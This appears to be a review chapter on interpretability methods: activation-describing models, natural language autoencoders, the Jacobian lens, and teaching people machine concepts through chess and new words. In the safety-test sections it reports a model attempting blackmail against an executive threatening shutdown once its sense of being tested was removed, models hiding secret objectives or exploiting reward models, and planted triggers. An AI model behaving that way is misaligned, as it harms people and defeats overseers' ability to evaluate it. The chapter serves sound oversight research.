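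Large language models have far more capacity, but training still rewards only distinctions that improve their predictions, so it does little to reinforce a difference that matters a great deal to people but seldom changes the next word. To check whether a model represents a particular term, researchers could collect pairs of passages that differ only in whether the term applies, and see whether a linear probe can separate them. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the difference, but a failure could mean either that the model merged the two cases or that it stores the difference in a form a linear probe can't detect.

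## Describing a model's internal states in sentences

A list of feature labels can't distinguish a scientist who left Germany from one who moved there, but a sentence can. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to describe another model's activations in prose.

### Training a model to read activations

Pan and colleagues introduced the basic method, LatentQA, in 2024. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of activations, a question about them and the answer. To make one, researchers give the target model (the one they want to read) an instruction such as "act like a pirate", run it on a conversation and save its activations. Another language model writes a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the answer. A describing model, usually a copy of the target, then receives the question, with the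 saved activations replacing part of its input. Researchers train it to reproduce the other model's answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describing models on about a million more varied examples. Some were questions about instructions, as in LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the describing model had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the saved activations. These examples can be made from any text without labels.

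They insert an activation v at a placeholder token, where the describing model already has an activation h, by computing

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length puts activations from different layers on the same scale. It also discards the length, so no description can distinguish two activations that differ only in length.

The main tests used models trained to hide something. In one, twenty versions of a small Google model each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the describing model had never seen activations from a specially trained model. Asked one direct question, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. In another test, the target followed encoded instructions that it kept secret, and the describing model scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method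 of that kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, clever prompting of the target worked better than reading its activations.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a bottleneck between the activations and the text. An encoder compresses the activations into a few active concepts from a learned list, and a decoder must use those concepts to predict the text that follows. An overseer can then see which concepts an answer depended on, which is harder when a describing model receives the whole activation. But someone still has to work out what the concepts mean, as with the features in a sparse autoencoder.

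### Whether the description comes from the activation

Suppose a target model processes a sentence about the United States, and a describing model correctly answers "dollar" when asked about the currency. The describing model may have found "dollar" in the target's activations, or it may have found only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish between these possibilities. It calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

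Researchers first gave an ordinary copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B only the original text and the question, without any activations. Across six kinds of factual question, it averaged 64%, the same as a describing model trained with LatentQA. For Ministral 8B, the copy without activations averaged 68%, against 61% for the describing model. Earlier researchers had used these questions to show that describing models work, but a good score isn't evidence that a model reads activations, because a model can do as well without them.

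Next, a separate model was trained to rebuild the input text from the activations. An ordinary model given only the rebuilt text again averaged about 64%. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a describing model to answer by reconstructing it.

In the most revealing experiment, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people whose countries, foods and sports were also invented, so the describing model couldn't know them. The target learned the facts, but the describing model got 0% on all six attributes. When the people had real countries that fitted their names, the describing model got the country right 72% of the time. That fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people.

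They also reversed the roles, so that the describing model knew facts about the invented people and the target didn't. A faithful description would have contained none of those facts. Yet two description methods gave the attribute the describing model knew 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the describing model could clearly report knowledge that the target lacked.

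This is the experimental counterpart of the human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the vault's video. A describing model can likewise match every label by drawing its own conclusions from the text. Comparing its answers with the labels can't reveal this, because whoever wrote the labels also relied on the text. Li and colleagues could detect it only because they had chosen what the target knew. The vault's owner can't run such a test for a kind of tampering that nobody understands.

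The failure doesn't seem to be inherent in the method. Karvonen and colleagues report that their describing models can recover biographical facts that a target learned in training and that don't appear in the input. Reconstructing the prompt also wouldn't reveal a secret word that isn't in it. Still, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that these models are hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the surrounding text. As one remedy, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the describing model disagree. If the describing model changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

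### Rebuilding an activation from its description

All the question-answering methods require correct answers known in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

They start with two copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

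1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, a version of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes descriptions and receives a reward based on how well the reconstructor reproduces the activations from them. The final scores were 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the second stage raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

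The first stage teaches the verbaliser to imitate a reader who has seen the text but not the activation. For Gemma, this stage accounts for more than half of the final score. The rest may reflect the model's own processing, or only finer details of the text. Some descriptions quote the input, although a length limit keeps them from copying all of it.

A score of 0.71 means that 29% of the variance is missing from the rebuilt activation. The score directly measures what the description lost, but only as an average, like the bits lost by the word "stuffy". If the difference between a weld and an ice plug accounted for 1% of the variance in a port system's activations, omitting it from the description would lower the score from 0.71 to 0.70.

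Longer descriptions preserve more information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed the descriptions to two or three sentences, the score fell substantially. A reconstructor trained on short descriptions might have done better, so this doesn't establish how much a short description can preserve. But longer text takes more compute to produce and more time to read. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens.

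The descriptions capture general themes more reliably than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might identify the subject correctly but name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. An overseer could therefore read a sentence that seems to draw a fine distinction when only its coarse theme is reliable.

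### When words have a private meaning

A description can get a high reconstruction score without meaning what a human reader would take it to mean. The two models could use "dogs" to mean baking recipes and still rebuild every activation. In early runs without the summary stage, some descriptions became garbled while their scores went up.

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly each time, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order. But this test would miss a code that survives translation. If "dogs" stood for recipes, a reconstructor that can process French could decode "chiens" the same way.

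Their results include a mild case of this. Deleting a false claim hurt the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the passage than when it was unrelated, though the effect was noisy. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle apparently helps the reconstructor because it indicates roughly the right subject, but a human reader would take it to mean that the passage mentions that chronicle.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers a more direct check by starting some autoencoders from deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a recipe as a text about dogs. If an autoencoder can reach a high score from that start while still writing about dogs, the score is weak evidence of what its words mean.

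Editing the descriptions gives some evidence that they keep their ordinary meaning. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of its activations and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, as an English reader of the edited text would expect. The setup was fragile, and the original preference for even numbers apparently doesn't appear in the public version of the model.

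### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model is ready to put into words.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, at that position in the text and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

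J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual contribution to the final layer. The model's output weights then convert that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because J is an average, it picks out what generally makes the model more likely to output a word, whether or not it does so in response to a particular prompt. Each token has its own direction, and about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

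The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Its contents are meaningful only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

Even so, this small part has a large effect on the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts of this kind.

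Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped in the J-space part of another concept, that concept appeared in the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder.

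Other tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped the word naming that language. They did the same with the number of characters in a line.

| What the model had to do | Did the swap change the result? |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes |
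| Continue the passage in the same language | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | No |
| State how many characters a line has | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes |
| Break its own lines at a matching width | No |

In the last task, the model broke its lines in the right places even though the number didn't appear in the lens. When the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, the model could still judge grammar, classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. But with the strongest version of this intervention, its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero.

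So human terms may still be able to express a state outside the J-space. The length of a line, for example, is an ordinary number that the model can state when a question calls for it. Much of what lies outside also seems to keep track of grammar. The lens also misses things that people can say, because it covers only concepts with a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The 10% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how much of the machine's vocabulary people could understand.

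This suggests caution about reconstruction scores, because a small share of the variance can evidently control the answer. The 29% of the variance missing from Gemma's rebuilt activations is about three times the largest share that the J-space had in Claude, though the two figures come from different models and methods and can't be compared exactly.

### Tests on distinctions that matter for safety

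One distinction that matters for safety is whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real. If it behaves well only because it detects a test, an overseer should be slower to deploy it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They described its activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated such recognition. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

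The rate doesn't estimate how often the model recognises a test. In one evaluation, the model's own output mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affects behaviour in that same evaluation. An AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

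| | Words left in place | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

An overseer who saw only the model's original actions would have found no blackmail. The lens identified a distinction that partly explained why the model did not blackmail anyone, although it still declined in most runs after the removal.

A test on a model trained to cheat at coding tasks had a less clear-cut result. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its lens but hardly ever in that of a comparison model. However, the words had already appeared earlier in its training, after it had trained on documents about cheating but before it trained on the coding tasks where it learned to cheat. Training on those tasks made the words more frequent. An overseer therefore can't tell from their presence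 alone whether a model has learned to cheat or only learned about cheating, and the two might require different responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their descriptions on a model with a planted objective. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of faults in the reward models that score AI responses, and it learned to exploit those faults and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the descriptions sometimes discovered this without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the study. The objection from Li and colleagues applies here, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the suspect model and could have remembered the study rather than read it from the activation. But descriptions from a later layer didn't mention reward models, so the contents of the activation seem to matter. Either source would be useful in an audit,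 since the knowledge came from the suspect model in both cases.

In all these tests, researchers looked for something they could already name, such as a test, a cheat or a secret word. None of the tests started with two machine states that call for different actions but get the same description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a possible case, in which a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. They are unsure whether their descriptions would reveal it. Researchers could test this by describing activations with and without the trigger, then checking whether the activations rebuilt from those descriptions still differ.

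## Teaching people machine concepts in chess and through new words

Most of the methods so far translate a machine's states into words people already have. The alternative is to add the machine's concept to the human vocabulary. Chess is a convenient place to try this because programs have long played better than any person and a player's progress is easy to measure.

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in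 AlphaZero*, 2025).

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and following the one it estimates to be best. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along that continuation with those along a worse one from the same search. They reasoned that if the better continuation relies on a concept, its activations should show more of that concept than those of the worse one.

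They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations at one layer, and look for a nonzero v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the better and worse continuations. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. If the plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method needs no human labels. To favour advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

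Many directions found this way apply to only one position or duplicate a known idea, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. In the examples they report, it improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

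The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction twice, once from activations on AlphaZero's own games and once from activations on human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters. The second filter tests novelty only against games people have played, so a grandmaster might still have thought of an idea that passes.

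### Four grandmasters

Each of the four players had won a world championship title. They first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

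| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.)

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But given these results, the usual standard error across 13 concepts can't be much below 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than their figure suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, scores would rise on at least 8 of the 10 concepts where they changed about 5% of the time.

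In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's move weakens the black king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, keep developing, and stand better. White loses after the same sacrifice if the pawn hasn't moved. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

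Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the players were unused to the combination, and one of them called part of a related plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues could describe each plan move by move, but they struggled to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Their label for another concept was roughly "piece manoeuvres that span the board", and they warn that such labels oversimplify.

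A grandmaster can see the whole chessboard and describe any position exactly, but the players lacked AlphaZero's way of grouping positions. A list of every position a concept covers would define it in human terms, but nobody could read the list. So the study tests whether people can learn a concept whose full description is unreadable, not whether they can learn to distinguish states that look the same to them, such as a weld and an ice plug behind the same cover.

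### What the players may have learned

The network experiment included a student that trained on random positions, but the study of people had no such control group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already search for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but a few more players studying random AlphaZero puzzles would have been better evidence. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

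The scores might also understate what the players learned. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

The way the concepts were selected is a more serious limit for oversight. The players saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples, so their results are weak evidence about the 97.6% that failed that test. An overseer can't select concepts by how easy they are to teach. If a machine's concept distinguishes ice plugs from welds, the overseer needs it even if it is hard to teach.

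*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the study also covered only standard chess. That paper examines a different network, which plays standard chess at about grandmaster level but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. A machine's concepts may depend on familiar positions, in which case a person who learned them perfectly would have the same weakness.

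### The case for new words

The chess puzzles taught concepts without language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should instead coin words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want machines to learn.

Hewitt and colleagues picture two overlapping circles, one for human concepts and one for machine concepts. The machine-only part might include whatever concepts led AlphaGo to play move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised expert commentators. They expect that even in the overlap, the human and machine versions of a concept would differ on close inspection.

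A human-only region can be consistent with the assumption that machine concepts refine human ones. The circles contain concepts, while refinement depends on which states a system can tell apart, so a model that tracks only atoms can refine "diamond" without having that concept. A missing word is even weaker evidence against the assumption. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym cut machine translation performance almost in half, though the models may well have had the concept under its older name.

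On their account, a successful new word has the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, and "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" fall in between. The concept must also be close enough to what people already know that they can learn it with help. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept of "sentiment", for example, is the same as theirs.

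This standard works better for conversation than for safety. People keep the words they use often, but an overseer may need a word for something rare, like the port's ice plugs.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. Gemma never complied when asked to ensure that an answer was 400 to 600 words long, or 600 to 1,000. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on answers of the right length. They used another new word to ask for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% for 10 random guesses. With the new word, its guesses were much more varied.

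Both words taught a human concept to a machine, but a third was meant to convey a machine's concept to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they negated it. When they used the negated word to ask for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. The new word helped the researchers notice this pattern, but they could describe it in ordinary English.

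The paper's title is also stronger than its argument. Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that existing words are sufficient by saying that those words may be able to describe any concept, but perhaps only at cumbersome length, as if people had to talk about houses without the word "house". This is an argument for abbreviations, which can't distinguish two states that have the same description in human terms. A word that people learn from examples might distinguish them, if the examples differ in some way people can learn to detect.

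### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model can define such a word. A language model represents each item in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add one item, say "blick", and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word. They then train this embedding on requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a blick answer", each paired with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Only the new embedding changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

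The researchers tested seven simple concepts on a small version of Gemma and measured how far each new word moved the model from its usual answers towards the training examples. A score of 100% means the answers matched those examples. They also asked the model for synonyms of the word and asked it twelve questions about the word's meaning, and a second model condensed the replies into a written definition. Gemma had never seen a definition of the word, so it could easily have made up its replies. To check them, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with the definition or the synonym and measured the effect again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

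| What the word asks for | New word | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| A wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| A long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

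In an informal test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Its reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been exposed to the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because people see them as unrelated but they have a similar effect on models.

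An overseer who learned that a word meant "lack" would have a definition that passed the test but explained almost nothing. The written definitions can fail in the same way. The one for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters and misspellings, and it scored 127%, but the training examples came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. A reader of the definition would expect gibberish and might not watch for plausible falsehoods. Plug-in evaluation misses this difference because it measures only how wrong the answers are.

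Some of the synonyms seem to describe the embedding the researchers started from. The word for using "like" began as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

People had chosen all seven concepts and could already name them. One later experiment came closer to a machine concept by using a new word for answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Nobody can see this property by reading the text. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the experiment tested only whether Gemma could produce such answers, and people may still be unable to recognise them.

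*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word from a collection of written definitions, again without changing the rest of the model. Users can then assert the word to encourage a behaviour or negate it to discourage it. This helps users give instructions, but someone must first be able to define the concept.

### Right on the examples, wrong elsewhere

A few examples rarely determine a concept. The labels in the SmartVault fitted both an honest reporter and a human simulator, and a person who learns from examples can also pick up the wrong concept. A player might conclude from the bishop puzzle that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen for long-term advantage. That fits the example, but a player who sacrificed the queen when the pawn wasn't on h6 would lose the game.

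Models can have trouble using new words in requests unlike those they were trained on. Five words trained on a single form of request had an average score of 101% on that form, 75% on other phrasings, and 52% on requests that combined two new words. Training on more varied requests raised the last two scores to 96% and 76%.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes a strict test for chess explanations. The researchers gave language models two groups of positions, one that followed from a good move and one that followed from a weaker move. Each model had to write a short program that detected a feature present in the first group and absent from the second. The researchers then tried the program on new positions, including near misses, which shared their early moves with a good continuation but had lost the advantage. One model proposed "Black has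 a pawn on d6", which separated the original examples but was also true of the near miss.

A feature's score was its accuracy on the worst of three groups of new positions. Eight models averaged between 3% and 17%. A method that collected features common in winning positions and then picked those that fitted the case raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. Using the test answers to pick the best feature from all eight models for each position gave 66%. This scoring is generous, but it suggests that combinations of ordinary chess terms can often separate good continuations from bad ones, and that the models have trouble finding them.

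Human approval is a weaker check. Fifteen titled players compared explanations and preferred those from the better method 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. An explanation can apparently satisfy a strong player without generalising well. Press and Golubev tested explanations, not teaching, but the same near misses would also be a good test for people. A teacher could show a grandmaster two positions that differ only in the pawn on h6 and ask which one the plan works in.

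### More knowledge than people can absorb

Even good teaching may be too slow. Christiano and colleagues worry that training AI assistants to explain everything the SmartVault's predictor has learned would take too many resources. They see no reason to expect science and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, to need equal effort to learn the same things, and they think gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge much more easily. For example, training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

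The chess study offers some contrary evidence, because learning from a teacher can be much faster than discovery. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student network did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Christiano and colleagues themselves suggest that people given a machine's finished model might understand it in a few years, even if discovering it would have taken them tens of thousands.

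A few years is still too long if the system is already in use. If an overseer needs two hours to learn each concept and the system has 10,000 concepts, learning them all would take ten years at 2,000 working hours a year. A hundred specialists could share the work and finish in about five weeks, but each would know only 1% of the concepts, and someone would have to work out which specialist should read which report. The specialists might also need a new set of lessons for the next version of the system.

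Nobody needs to learn every concept, and the port's overseer could learn in a minute that some seals are made of ice. It is harder to know which concepts to teach and to find trustworthy examples of them. The grandmasters could check AlphaZero's suggestions by analysing the board in front of them. But to teach an overseer to recognise ice plugs, someone has to find out which example containers have them, either by opening the seals or by trusting the system's answer.
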